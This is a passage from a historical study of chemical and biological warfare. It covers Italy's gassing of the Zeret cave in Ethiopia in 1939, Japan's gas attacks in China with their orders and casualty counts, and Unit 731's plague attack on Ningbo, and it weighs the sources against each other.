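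Historians who used Italian records found that the attacks had continued. Mattioli reports that the air force dropped between 7 and 38 of the large C.500.T mustard-gas bombs every month until the end of November 1936. By the summer of 1939 it had used about 350 of them against the resistance, along with 200 bombs filled with an arsenic compound. *Force versus law* cites the historian Roberto Gentilli's detailed count of about 100 tonnes of mustard-gas bombs.

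The two figures agree if Gentilli's is the weight of the bombs. At 280 kilograms each, 350 bombs weigh 98 tonnes, of which about 74 tonnes would be mustard gas. That is roughly a quarter of Mattioli's estimate for the 1935–1936 campaign.

Even these totals are probably incomplete. They cover only gas used by aircraft, but Dominioni found that ground troops used it too, and that the Italians filled mustard-gas bombs locally without recording it.

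### Mustard gas in Shewa, March 1939

By 1939 the strongest resistance was in Shewa, the central region around Addis Ababa, under Abebe Aregai. The Duke of Aosta, who had replaced Graziani as viceroy, had tried to negotiate with Abebe. General Ugo Cavallero, who commanded the armed forces, preferred to hunt him down, and early in 1939 Cavallero sidelined the viceroy.

Cavallero's orders banned looting and indiscriminate reprisals against civilians, because stopping to burn villages would slow the pursuit, but they did not rule out gas. On 16 March, two days after Italian columns had attacked Abebe's force, an air force general asked the field commander, Colonel Orlando Lorenzini, whether gas would help. Lorenzini replied that it was too late, but the air force dropped gas bombs anyway. Gas would have been more useful the day before, when the rebels were shut in a narrow valley, but the bombs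 had not been ready then.

A captain of the carabinieri, the Italian military police, reported the results on 20 March. Gas had killed about fifteen rebels and fatally injured some twenty other men, women and children. Eight more women and about ten children had reached the town of Mendida with gas injuries. The inhabitants of two districts had fled after losing their livestock, and relatives of dead rebels were coming in to ask for pardon. On 17 March, the day after the gas attack, Vice Governor Enrico Cerulli had told Lorenzini that people who submitted must immediately feel Italy's protection and justice.

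### The siege of the Zeret cave

On 30 March an Italian aircraft spotted a column of Abebe's followers heading for a large cave near the village of Zeret, in the highland district of Menz. Local people call the cave Amesegna Washa, the cave of the rebels. Teshome Shenkut, one of Abebe's lieutenants, led the group.

The Italian documents describe the column as a supply unit, but Dominioni believes it consisted of wounded men, servants, old people, and the wives and children of fighters. Italian dispatches also record armed resistance from inside the cave, and Cavallero later listed 188 captured rifles and a light machine gun. *In 1939, the Italians used mustard gas to massacre fleeing Ethiopians*, a reconstruction by the journalists Simoncelli and Lemmi, accounts for both the noncombatants and the armed resistance by describing a few hundred guerrillas with a large number of people who could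 not fight. Endaylalu adds that villagers from Menz had been using the cave as a refuge before the fighters came.

The occupants could have held out in the cave for some time, since it has its own water and they had brought grain and animals. *A social archaeology of colonial war in Ethiopia* (González-Ruibal, Sahle and Ayán Vila, 2011) uses the objects left behind to describe daily life underground, particularly the women's work that sustained it.

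The siege began on 2 or 3 April under Lieutenant Colonel Gennaro Sora. His men were within 50 meters of the entrance but could not get in. The entrance is partway down a cliff, under an overhang and behind a stone wall, and the defenders could fire on anyone who approached. Artillery, machine guns and grenades failed. Lorenzini sent a telegram asking for flamethrowers, which he said could end the siege without heavy losses, but someone at headquarters wrote "no" on it.

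Lorenzini had already asked for "special projectiles" on 30 March, and Dominioni thinks he very probably meant mustard gas. Volpi (2025) writes in *La strage di Caià Zeret*, citing a later book by Dominioni, that Sora requested a chemical platoon. Sora's defenders in Italy deny it. The platoon came from Massawa, on the Red Sea coast, with arsenic-based irritant shells and one C.500.T bomb.

At dawn on 9 April, Easter Sunday, the platoon exploded containers of mustard gas in front of the entrance and fired irritant shells into the cave. Survivors told Endaylalu that the gas took effect only after about nine hours. An essay in The New York Review of Books cites other testimony that people near the entrance died at once. Mustard gas rarely kills that quickly, so the explosions or shellfire may have caused those deaths. The gas also poisoned the lake that the people in the cave drank from.

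Teshome and about fifteen armed men broke out that night. A second breakout failed the next night, and at dawn on 11 April most of the people still inside surrendered. The Italians separated the men and older boys from the women and small children, and that morning they killed about 800 of the men and boys. They shot them in groups of fifty at the edge of a ravine, and by several accounts pushed some over alive. One prisoner worked his rope loose and ran. His daughter, Elfinesh Tegene, now looks after the cave.

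According to an unsigned army note, the shootings were "by order of the General Government," which would mean the viceroy. Dominioni suspects that the writer confused the viceroy's office with Cavallero's command. Simoncelli and Lemmi attribute the order to Mussolini, whose instruction to shoot all captured rebels was by then nearly three years old.

A few fighters held out in the side passages until 15 April. Lorenzini considered blowing up the entrance because the smell of the bodies made it hard to search the cave.

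### How the evidence came to light

Cavallero described the siege in a history of his command that he had printed in a few copies, but he left out the mass shooting. In the passages Dominioni quotes, he wrote that artillery had killed the more than 800 people whose bodies his troops found in the cave, and stressed how many women and children the troops had spared.

In 2004 Dominioni, then a doctoral student, found the unsigned note in the army archives in Rome. It is a single handwritten page that records both the gas and the shooting, with a map that was partly wrong. In April 2006 he and Yonatan Sahle, a young Ethiopian researcher, went to look for the cave, carrying letters of introduction from local clergy. People who lived nearby helped them find it. The entrance and its wall matched Sora's telegrams, and inside were hundreds of bones, four skulls, burned clothing and grain baskets.

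That autumn the son of Alessandro Boaglio, a sergeant in the chemical platoon, telephoned Dominioni. His father had left a diary in which he described placing the mustard gas himself and later seeing women and children from the cave covered in blisters.

An Ethiopian account had been in print since 1996. In 1993 the historian Irma Taddia had interviewed a man, identified as F.G., who had fought near Zeret. He remembered the gas, Teshome's escape, the separation of the women and the shooting of the men. He thought that aircraft had dropped the gas, which the Italian sources contradict. But he told his story more than ten years before Dominioni found the note, so the note cannot have been his source.

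Writers in Italy still dispute whether the gas used at Zeret killed anyone. According to Volpi, a study published by the army's historical office in 2010 found no official evidence of any gas deaths there. The study relies on a telegram in which Cavallero complained that the gas had failed because of walls inside the cave and the small quantity available. Gian Paolo Rivolta, a speleologist, argued from the cave's shape that most of the mustard gas had stayed outside.

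When Cavallero sent his telegram on 10 April, before the surrender, he was judging whether the gas had cleared the cave and could not yet have known how badly it had injured the people inside. Boaglio and the survivors, who were on opposite sides, both describe severe injuries, so the gas probably killed some people, though nobody can say how many. Most of the people whose cause of death is documented were shot.

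### How many people died

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, 15 April 1939 | 924 | Army count of "bandits" killed inside and outside the cave |
| Simoncelli and Lemmi | 800–1,500 | Documents and interviews |
| Dominioni, 2006 | 1,200–1,500 | Documents, grain stores and local accounts |
| Dominioni, 2008, in Volpi | 1,500–2,000 | Grain stores |
| F.G., interviewed in 1993 | About 2,000 | Personal estimate |
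| Teshome's memoir, in Endaylalu | More than 3,000 | Recollection |
| Endaylalu | 5,500 | Survivors' accounts |

In 2006, Dominioni estimated how many people the cave had held. He counted about fifty large grain baskets, which could hold some 2,500 kilograms of food. At 8 kilograms per person a month, that would have fed only 312 people for a month, fewer than the army said it had shot. He therefore assumed that they had brought supplies for a week, and his resulting estimate of 1,250 people depends almost entirely on that assumption.

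The Italian count somewhat supports Dominioni's first estimate. Sora reported 924 people killed and 360 women and children captured, 1,284 in all. But Dominioni also assumed that everyone in the cave died, while the Italians recorded those 360 as spared. Simoncelli and Lemmi write that the women and children were soon released but were dying of gas poisoning. If most of them died, the death toll would be close to the lower end of Dominioni's first estimate.

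The cave was probably too small for the highest figures to be right. Dominioni thought its two main chambers could have sheltered about 3,000 tightly packed people. Archaeologists have found the remains of only eighteen people inside. The New York Review of Books takes this as a sign that most victims died outside, but Teshome said he returned after the war and took hundreds of skulls to a church. A total of roughly 900 to 1,500 deaths fits the evidence best.

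### Gas as a tool of colonial policing

When Italy first used gas, in December 1935, an Ethiopian army was driving its troops back. Graziani could also claim some urgency in the summer of 1936, when tens of thousands of armed opponents were around Addis Ababa. At Zeret the Italians had surrounded the cave and faced no such threat. Gas saved Sora's men from a dangerous assault or a long wait. The Italians took another cave, at Cimas, by assault on 4 April, and the records contain no mention of gas there. They killed 59 fighters and reported sparing 62 women and 58 children.

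Italy claimed the people it was gassing as its own subjects, which in practice gave them less protection than enemy soldiers had. Its officers called them rebels and bandits and shot them when they surrendered. Italy could have argued that Ethiopia no longer existed as a party to the Geneva Protocol and that the gassing was police work, but the orders that Rochat and Dominioni quote do not mention the Protocol.

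Few outsiders saw these later attacks, so Mussolini had less reason to pause them than he had during the invasion. He still cared how the war looked abroad, and in March 1939 he welcomed the Shewa operation partly because it would discourage Ethiopian exiles in Djibouti and their foreign supporters. Cavallero's silence about the shootings suggests that he also knew they would look bad. If a norm influenced these men, it affected their actions less than their willingness to admit them.

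Mattioli calls gas a fairly safe way for the Italians to attack rebels in caves and rough country, though not always an effective one. Abebe Aregai survived the 1939 campaign and rebuilt his forces, and Italian commanders negotiated with him until March 1940. The Italians had plenty of gas left in August 1939, when, according to figures Dominioni cites, their chemical service held 476 tonnes of liquid agents and more than 62,000 shells.

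## Japan's gas attacks in China, 1937–1945

Full-scale war between Japan and China began on 7 July 1937, when their troops clashed at the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing. According to Chinese documents, Japan first attacked with gas on 18 July 1937 and last did so on 8 May 1945. American chemical officers in occupied Tokyo collected these claims in GHQ, AFPAC's *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946). Japan started with tear gas and took almost two years to order the use of blister agents, whereas Italy had used mustard gas from its first attack in Ethiopia.

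### Okunoshima and the army's gases

According to Tanaka's article on the role of chemists in Japan's gas warfare, *日本の毒ガス戦と化学者* (2024), the Japanese army began organized research on gas in 1917. In 1925 it brought in Walther Metzener, a German who had worked on gas during the First World War, to teach its specialists for two years. The Treaty of Versailles barred the army from employing a German for this purpose, so a Japanese drug company hired him on its behalf.

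The army's main gas factory opened in 1929 on Ōkunoshima, a small island in the Inland Sea near Hiroshima. *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia, 2018) puts its total output at 6,616 tons. More than 6,800 people worked there, including over a thousand teenagers. Gas injured many of the workers because their protective clothing was poor and the tanks leaked. By 1937 the authorities had removed the island from official maps. They also blocked the windows of passing trains with planks. Britain made about five times as much gas as Japan, Germany ten times and the United States twenty times.

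Japanese orders referred to the agents by color. Green meant tear gas, red meant arsenic compounds that cause sneezing and vomiting, yellow meant the blister agents mustard gas and lewisite, blue meant phosgene, and brown meant hydrogen cyanide. The same codes appear in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Description of the ACW*, a guide to the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China.

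Shipping records survive only for fiscal years 1937 to 1941. *Disposing of Japan's World War II Poison Gas in China* reports that 571,946 chemical shells were sent to China in that period and 268,010 to Southeast Asia.

### What the Chinese army had

The Japanese army looked into China's capacity for gas warfare before it moved on to agents stronger than tear gas, though it allowed tear gas before it could have known much. In July 1937 it formed its first gas units for combat, and it soon sent mortar battalions, a field laboratory and a gas depot to China. Tanaka writes that the laboratory and the depot went home before long because the army had found that it need not fear a Chinese gas attack. The GHQ, AFPAC report adds that in October 1937 the army set up a laboratory in Shanghai to gather intelligence on how well the Chinese had prepared for gas warfare.

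In *No Retaliation in Kind*, a study based largely on American interrogations of Japanese officers, Grunden writes that the Chinese forces had no chemical weapons at all. He argues that the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind was the most important factor in where Japan used gas. Doglia also finds that China lacked the technical ability to retaliate with gas.

Some Chinese soldiers had gas masks, and Japanese officers assessed their quality. On 15 April 1939, the chemical section of the army's training inspectorate published a top-secret manual, "Lessons from the China Incident," whose sixth chapter examined the Chinese army "from the Point of View of Chemical Warfare." According to the manual, Chinese masks were of poor quality, there were not enough for every soldier, and many of the men who had one did not know how to use it. Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare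 in China* describes Chinese who made their own masks by wrapping crushed charcoal or pebbles in cloth.

Like De Bono's papers on Ethiopia, the manual was about protection. Such information also helps an army judge how well gas will work, since gas works best on men without masks. Four weeks after the manual appeared, the high command ordered units in China to try out blister agents. The manual is good evidence of what Japanese gas specialists knew by then, but it does not show that their findings led to the order.

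### The orders

The Japanese government had most of the army's remaining records destroyed on 15 August 1945, so historians have reconstructed the orders from scattered copies. The most important order, Directive 452, came to light in 1994. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* quotes its central sentence. Two other dates in the table come from a passage in Herbert Bix's biography of Emperor Hirohito, reprinted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare* (2005), and from WW2DB's online chronology *11 Apr 1938*.

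| Date | What the order allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1937 | Tear gas, for the Japanese garrison army in north China | Tanaka |
| 11 April 1938 | Gas in Inner Mongolia; probably part of the permission for vomiting gas that Tanaka dates to 1938 | WW2DB |
| 13 May 1939 | Directive 452: units are to use "special material yellow" in occupied territory and study its value | Wakabayashi |
| July 1940 | Gas, for the army in south China | Far Outliers |
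| 1940 | Apparently blister agents by any means except spraying from aircraft | Tanaka |
| July 1944 | Nothing: the chief of the general staff prohibits the use of gas | Tanaka |

Many field commanders disliked gas at first. Wakabayashi writes that they thought it demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. The early attacks were mostly trials to give the army experience for the war it expected with the Soviet Union. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had become so strong that Japanese units were using gas routinely. The commanders' distaste is some evidence of a norm against gas among Japanese officers, but it lasted less than a year once the fighting became difficult.

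According to Doglia, the Army Ministry in Tokyo forbade lethal gas at the start of the war because it feared international repercussions. He suggests that the League of Nations' feeble response to Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia may have made the Japanese bolder. This is plausible, but he cites no Japanese order that mentions Ethiopia.

The American investigators concluded in 1946 that the chief of the army general staff had authorized gas in China, probably without first consulting the emperor. But Bix later wrote that Hirohito himself approved the July 1940 request, and Japanese historians generally agree that directives like number 452 normally went out with his knowledge and approval.

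### Two levels of permission

General Hata Shunroku commanded the Central China Expeditionary Force for most of 1938 and, from 1941, all the Japanese armies in China outside Manchuria. On 11 April 1946, Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service asked him who could authorize gas. In the answers that Grunden quotes, Hata said troops could use tear gas and sneezing gas at any time without specific permission. He said there was "no blanket authority" for what he called poison gas, which required approval from Imperial General Headquarters, the high command in Tokyo.

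Hata also told the Americans that headquarters had approved his request to use tear and sneezing gas in 1938. The two statements are compatible if headquarters gave a general approval and left each later attack to the officers on the spot. When Beebe asked whether he had ever told his troops to stop, Hata said no, because they could use sneezing gas "without stopping."

This arrangement depended on a firm distinction between irritants and other gases. Hata defined poison gas as gas that kills or permanently disables, such as mustard gas, lewisite and phosgene. Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, separated "harassing agents" from "casualty agents" and told Beebe that police all over the world used tear gas and sneezing gas. General Kawabe Masakazu, Hata's chief of staff in 1938, called the red agent "special smoke." A 1936 military textbook had presented gas to Japanese trainees as a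 humane weapon that did not kill.

The distinction is reasonable for tear gas used in the open, but not for the red agents. In high concentrations, these damage the deeper airways, cause vomiting and difficulty breathing, and have killed people, according to *旧軍毒ガス弾の種類*, the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's reference list of the old army's gas munitions. The 1939 manual itself recorded that some Chinese soldiers had suffocated after pushing their noses and mouths into the ground to escape the smoke.

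Irritants could also make it easier to kill by other means. Hata said that Chinese troops, most of whom had no masks, would "break and run" the minute sneezing gas reached them. The historian Awaya Kentaro, whose work Wakabayashi summarizes, argues that Japanese soldiers often used gas to incapacitate men long enough to kill them with bayonets, swords or bullets. Such deaths left little sign that gas had been involved. Tojo's comparison with police tear gas leaves out these killings, since police use tear gas to break up a crowd without killing anyone.

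### Wuhan, 1938

The most intensive documented use of gas in the war came during the Japanese advance on Wuhan, the main center of Chinese resistance on the Yangtze after the fall of Nanjing. *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Deng and Evans, 1997) reports that two Japanese armies made over 375 gas attacks between 20 August and 12 November 1938, an average of more than four a day. The armies used more than 9,000 chemical mortar rounds and 43,000 cylinders of toxic smoke. The figures come from Ji Xueren, a Chinese military historian who worked from Chinese and Japanese records.

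Most of the evidence indicates that these agents were irritants. Hata admitted using tear and sneezing gas in the campaign. In September a British intelligence officer in Hong Kong obtained a cylinder that Chinese troops had captured on the Yangtze front, and analysis there identified the contents as the red sneezing agent. The Chinese told him that the Japanese often used this gas in the later stages of the advance.

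A group of casualties from early July, before the main offensive, does not fit this pattern. After fighting at Matang, downriver from Wuhan, a British doctor named Talbot examined nineteen Chinese soldiers in hospitals at Nanchang. Six were very seriously ill, and he expected five of them to die. Four other suspected gas victims had died the day before he arrived. The US embassy accepted his diagnosis without question, and American military intelligence later concluded that the agent was apparently mustard gas.

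If that is correct, Japanese units used mustard gas ten months before Directive 452, either without permission or with permission of which no record survives. The men may instead have breathed a very heavy dose of red smoke. Grunden cites an American summary that found no proof of lethal gas before the fall of 1939, which suggests that some in Washington were not convinced about Matang.

Gas appealed to Japanese commanders in China partly because they often had fewer men than their opponents. At Wuhan they used it routinely in attacks. The smoke drove soldiers without masks from their positions, and the infantry moved in. Gas would have been much less useful against well-trained troops with good masks, even if those troops had no gas of their own.

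Japanese forces also used gas in the north that autumn. Deng and Evans write that on 1 October 1938 the army fired over 2,500 chemical shells into an area of 2,700 square meters at Dingxiang, in Shanxi province. That would be almost one shell per square meter, so the reported area is probably wrong.

### Blister agents in Shanxi, 1939

In 2019 the historian Matsuno Seiya announced that he had found a gas battalion's own report on an operation in the mountains of Shanxi in July 1939. It runs to about 100 pages and includes copies of orders and records of each bombardment. The Japan Times (2019) gives the numbers of shells:

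| Date | Red shells | Yellow shells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 31 | 0 |
| 17 July | 60 | 28 |
| 18 July | 140 | 20 |

The first bombardment targeted a Chinese machine-gun position, and the second supported an infantry attack. The battalion's officers had judged the red shells necessary to dislodge the Chinese from a strong mountain base. Afterward they rated the yellow shells "extremely effective."

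Two months after headquarters told units in Directive 452 to try yellow (blister) agents and study their value, a battalion did both, firing 48 yellow shells and assessing the results. According to Matsuno, this is the first confirmed record of Japanese ground troops using a blister agent in China.

Matsuno believes the army knew it was breaking international law and probably chose a remote place because the attack would be harder to expose there. Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it had ratified the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare, which banned poison and poisoned weapons. The army also needed to dislodge a dug-in enemy from the Shanxi mountains, so secrecy may not have been its only reason for attacking there.

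### Yichang, October 1941

By October 1941 the Japanese held Yichang, a Yangtze port upriver from Wuhan, behind a belt of fortified posts. Chinese troops attacked and broke through. According to the American intelligence file that Wakabayashi reproduces, the Japanese then fired gas shells at them from the rear and flanks as a last resort to prevent a Chinese victory.

American officials did not at first believe Chinese spokesmen who announced that the Japanese had used gas on 6, 9 and 10 October. The US military attaché called the reports vague and unreliable, and Russians in Chongqing, the Chinese wartime capital, also had serious doubts. Jack Belden, an American reporter whom the attaché's office knew and respected, then came back from the front with a detailed account. He had not seen the attack, but he had seen casualties and talked to Red Cross doctors and soldiers. The Chemical Warfare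 Service studied the reports and concluded that the gas was lewisite.

An American chemical officer on the staff of General Joseph Stilwell, who commanded US forces in the China-Burma-India theater, also investigated. According to Grunden's summary of his findings, the Japanese shelled the Chinese with gas for more than four hours and dropped over 300 gas bombs during three days of fighting that began on 8 October. The officer confirmed the use of mustard gas and tear gas and found signs of lewisite. He counted 1,600 casualties, of whom 600 died.

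More than a third of the casualties at Yichang died, a far higher share than among British mustard-gas casualties in the First World War. The Chinese lacked masks, protective clothing and hospitals, which must explain part of the difference. The count may also include men killed by bullets or ordinary shells while they were blinded or choking. Stilwell did not take up his command until 1942, and his officer could hardly have separated the causes of death so long afterward.

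Japanese documents support the Chinese account. Awaya and another historian, Yoshimi Yoshiaki, conclude from army papers that only the last-minute use of gas saved the Japanese from a disastrous defeat at Yichang. Irritants had helped an advancing army move faster at Wuhan, but lethal gas decided a battle that Japan was about to lose at Yichang. Yichang is therefore stronger evidence that gas was militarily useful than any single Italian attack in Ethiopia.

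On 15 November 1941, three weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Brigadier General Sherman Miles of US military intelligence summarized the evidence on Japan's use of gas for the US Army's chief of staff. He wrote that Japan had so far used gas as an experiment, for training, or to get its troops out of difficulty, and would use it in future "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable." He did not mention law or conscience as a possible limit. Japan's use of vomiting and blister agents in China rose in 1942 and 1943, even after President Franklin Roosevelt threatened in June 1942 to retaliate on China's behalf.

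### Guerrillas and villages

In north China the Japanese also fought Communist guerrillas who lived among the villagers. The army's campaigns there became known as the "Three Alls": burn all, kill all, loot all. Ji counted 423 gas attacks in these campaigns, with more than 33,000 casualties among fighters and civilians. That is an average of 78 casualties per attack, compared with 28 in attacks on regular Chinese troops.

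Gas attacks on civilians in enclosed spaces may account for some of the difference. On 28 May 1942 Japanese troops used choking gas on people hiding in tunnels under the village of Beitan, in Hebei province, and killed over 800 of them, according to Deng and Evans. The circumstances resemble those at the Zeret cave three years earlier, but Deng and Evans attribute the deaths at Beitan to gas rather than shooting.

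### How many attacks and how many casualties

Published totals for the whole war range from 886 to 2,091 attacks in Grunden and from 889 to 2,900 in a summary by BICC, a research institute in Bonn. Only two of the totals come with a detailed casualty count.

| Count | Attacks | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, July 1937 to November 1941 | 876 | Not given |
| Lowest totals in Grunden and BICC | 886 and 889 | Not given |
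| Chinese Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 |
| Ji, 1991 | 2,091 | About 80,000, including some 10,000 deaths |
| Highest total in BICC | 2,900 | Not given |

The lowest totals are very close to the number of attacks that China had announced by November 1941, so they probably leave out attacks from most of the last three and a half years of the war.

Wakabayashi gives two reasons why Ji's count is higher than the Nationalist count. The Nationalists counted almost exclusively attacks on regular troops, most of them their own, and Ji added attacks on Communist guerrillas. Ji also found army telegrams and accounts by Japanese prisoners of war that the earlier count had missed. Guerrilla areas account for 423 of his 779 additional attacks and about 33,000 of his 43,000 additional casualties. The remaining 356 attacks and roughly 10,000 casualties come from new evidence about regular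 troops.

The Chinese army published Ji's book in 1991, when China was demanding that Japan take full responsibility for removing the chemical munitions it had left behind, and Ji openly condemned the Japanese government for evading its guilt. Awaya nevertheless considered the book highly reliable and found that it agreed with Japanese army documents on many points.

Summaries of the book also differ. In his 1992 notes, Wakabayashi gives figures that put Communist fighters and civilians at about 41 percent of the casualties, but in *Documents* he reports their share as almost 80 percent. The lower figure follows from Ji's own numbers.

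No count of gas injuries can be exact, because they were hard to confirm. In the fall of 1937, ten days after an alleged attack, an American officer and two naval doctors visited a Nanjing hospital to see three or four men said to have mustard burns. The British doctor thought the trouble "might have been scabies," but the Austrian head of the hospital and several Chinese doctors, including the minister of health, certified in writing that it was mustard gas. Irritants often leave no lasting mark, so many of their victims must have gone unrecorded.

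Ji could identify the gas in only 671 attacks. In 125 of them, about 19 percent, it was mustard gas or another lethal agent. Among regular troops, he counted about 6,000 deaths in 47,000 casualties. This death rate of roughly 13 percent is high for gas attacks that mostly used irritants. Likely reasons are that Chinese troops lacked masks and that the Japanese used gas in enclosed places.

The Nationalist figure of about 37,000 casualties is a reasonable minimum for regular forces, even if it includes some doubtful cases. Ji's estimate of 80,000 is the best available for soldiers and civilians together, but the part of that total from guerrilla areas depends on records that few outsiders have examined.

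### What the generals denied

Beebe questioned Tojo on 2 April 1946, a few weeks before the war crimes trial in Tokyo began, and Kawabe and Hata soon afterward. All three, who had good reason to lie, admitted the use of irritants but denied everything else.

Tojo had been war minister from July 1940 to July 1944. He said that nobody could use gas in China without his consent, and that he had refused a request for casualty agents from the supreme commander there. He said he had opposed gas because international law forbade it, American industry could make far more of it, and Japan was very vulnerable to attack. Beebe then asked how he reconciled international law with the use of harassing agents on the Chinese. Tojo answered that police used harassing agents too, and asked, "How about the atom bomb?"

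The American investigators considered Tojo generally reliable, but his account of China does not fit the record. Japanese forces used blister agents at Yichang while he was war minister, and the wider permission of 1940 apparently still stood. He may have exaggerated his control, since the GHQ, AFPAC report found that military decisions belonged to the chiefs of staff and that the army chief had authorized gas in China. Even so, if he followed the use of gas as closely as he claimed, he would have heard about Yichang.

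Kawabe's denial was the least believable. He said of mustard gas, lewisite and phosgene that "no one had it" and that their use "was not thought about." Okunoshima had been making mustard gas since 1929. From January 1939, Kawabe had also been a senior officer of the training inspectorate, which ran the army's gas warfare school, and the 1939 manual bore his name. When Beebe showed him the manual, he insisted that the suffocated soldiers must have died from special smoke, which he still maintained was not toxic. Beebe also asked about a battle in which troops had used six or seven thousand smoke candles, and Kawabe said he did not remember.

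Tojo's statement also contradicts Kawabe's, because a request for casualty agents from the commander in China would mean that somebody in the army had thought about using them. Hata, who held that command for most of Tojo's time as war minister, denied that his forces had used such agents.

Some of what Hata said about 1938 may have been true. The evidence that the army used lethal gas at Wuhan is weak, and the first known order to use blister agents dates from May 1939. But he was war minister when the army was using yellow shells in China, and commander-in-chief there at the time of Yichang. Grunden concludes that all three men were obviously lying about the agents. He adds that the army had deliberately left responsibility for lethal gas unclear, which later helped its leaders avoid prosecution.

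Beebe had never seen Directive 452 or the battalion report from Shanxi, but he did have other evidence. An American list of October 1944 covered 65 reported incidents, most involving vomiting or blister agents. One entry mentioned a possible nerve agent, but that was probably a mistake, since Tanaka's list of the gases the army produced in quantity includes no nerve agents.

Fukuda Masaki, then second in command of the Japanese military's chemical school, still made the generals' distinction in 1985. He claimed that the army had used only gases like the red agent, which in his view no treaty banned. For years the Japanese government maintained that it had sent only incapacitating agents such as tear gas to China. It gave up that position in the 1990s, after Japanese and Chinese teams surveyed abandoned munitions and Japan acknowledged that they included mustard gas and lewisite.

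## Japan's biological attacks, 1939–1942

The Japanese army also attacked with disease, though far less often than with gas, and it assigned these attacks to a secret medical organization instead of its gas troops. Most of the known targets were in China, which had no biological weapons, but the first was the army of the Soviet Union, which had its own biological weapons program.

### Ishii Shiro and Unit 731

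Ishii Shiro was an army doctor and microbiologist who had spent two years studying laboratories in Europe and the United States. In 1932 he persuaded his superiors to start a biological weapons program. According to Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the Protocol had helped to convince him that such weapons were worth developing. After reading the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty, Ishii reasoned that states would not have banned the weapons unless the weapons had real potential.

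Ishii began experiments on prisoners in 1933 in Manchuria, the region of northeast China that Japan had occupied. In 1936 the army made his organization an official part of its forces there, as an epidemic prevention department. It became known as Unit 731 and moved into a large complex at Pingfan, outside Harbin. Sister units followed in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou, and in Singapore after Japan captured it in 1942. At the end of 1939 the network had 10,045 staff, almost half of them in Tokyo and Pingfan, according to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005). *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* (Harris) gives an estimate of more than 20,000, but this includes units outside Ishii's command, such as Unit 100, which worked on poisons and on diseases of animals and crops.

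Doctors in these units infected prisoners with plague, cholera, anthrax and other diseases, and dissected some of them alive. Tsuneishi counts 850 recorded deaths by July 1943, using a 1947 American report and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took back to Japan. The total includes 66 people from a plague epidemic in Changchun, who may not have been experimental subjects. It excludes deaths in weapons tests at an outdoor site and everyone killed in the last two years of the war. Specialists widely accept an estimate of about 3,000 deaths at Pingfan alone.

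### Nomonhan, 1939

From May to September 1939, Japanese and Soviet forces fought around Nomonhan, on the disputed border between Manchuria and Mongolia. By late August, about 57,000 Soviet and Mongolian troops were beating 25,000 Japanese. That month, men from Ishii's unit contaminated a river that supplied the Soviet troops with water.

Historians disagree about what the attack was for and how well it worked. Grunden and Tuovinen write that Unit 731 wanted to slow the Red Army's advance. They call the results mixed, but encouraging enough for the army to set up several more biological units. Tsuneishi thinks that few Soviet soldiers fell ill. He says Ishii's group knew beforehand that the method was unlikely to work, and infers that they went ahead to test it in combat. The only death he reports is that of a Japanese soldier who spilled some of the contaminated water, caught typhoid and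 died in an army hospital at Hailar.

The founding dates of the sister units make it doubtful that the Nomonhan attack encouraged the army to create them. The Beijing unit dates from February 1938, and those in Nanjing and Guangzhou from April 1939, four months before the attack. Only the Singapore unit came later. Nomonhan may still have encouraged Ishii to try larger attacks in 1940. Ishii may have intended the Nomonhan attack both as a trial and as a way to delay the enemy, since a commander who was losing a battle had little reason to refuse a trial that might help him.

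The effect on the Soviet side is unknown, and neither account gives Soviet casualty figures. A photograph in a Japanese defense archive places Ishii near the battlefield on 12 July 1939, but this is weak evidence of an attack because his organization also purified water for Japanese troops.

### Ningbo, October 1940

The next year Unit 731 began attacking cities in central China, with the Nanjing unit as its forward base. Tsuneishi describes these attacks as field trials. An opinion writer in China Daily objects to calling them tests, because the word suggests preparation for an attack rather than the attack itself. Both descriptions can be true, because Ishii tested whether the weapon worked by trying to start an epidemic in an inhabited city.

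On the morning of 27 October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the center of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai with about 300,000 people. The first victim died on 30 October. By 2 November the authorities had recognized an epidemic and sealed off the area, and the next day they identified the disease as plague. It had killed 37 people by then. The last two victims died on 2 December.

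Two researchers from Ningbo traced the dead and published a list of 106 names in 1994. Wilson (2016), in *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology*, counted 74 deaths among 78 cases and found that the epidemic had wiped out seven families. By 2018 the same research had raised the count to 112 deaths among 165 cases. The number of survivors rose from 4 to 53, so the 2016 count had probably missed many people who recovered.

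The list of names and the 2018 count agree closely, so Ningbo's death toll is the best established of any of these attacks. A much higher figure of 1,554 deaths also circulates, but it is hard to reconcile with an outbreak that the city contained in five weeks and whose victims local researchers tried to identify individually.

Tsuneishi considers Ningbo a military failure because the army had risked heavy bombers on a low-level flight over a city to kill about a hundred people. Ishii was also disappointed, and in February 1941 he reported to the Kwantung Army's medical chief that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought."

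Proving that Japan caused the epidemic took much longer than counting the dead. Former members of Unit 731 described the attack to a Soviet military court, but Wilson points out that nobody may ever know whether their captors coerced them. The men had also supported the operation without releasing the plague themselves. American missionaries in Ningbo wrote about an epidemic but did not describe anyone starting it.

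Better evidence came from Japan. According to Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, the wartime journal of Imoto Kumao, an army staff officer, and the wartime research papers of Kaneko Jun'ichi, a doctor in Unit 731, established when and where the attacks took place and whom they harmed. Soviet interrogators could not have influenced either source. In August 2002 the Tokyo District Court also found that the army had spread plague, typhoid and other diseases in Ningbo, Quzhou and Changde (The Christian Science Monitor, *Belatedly, Japan admits use of germ warfare*).

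### Jinhua and Changde

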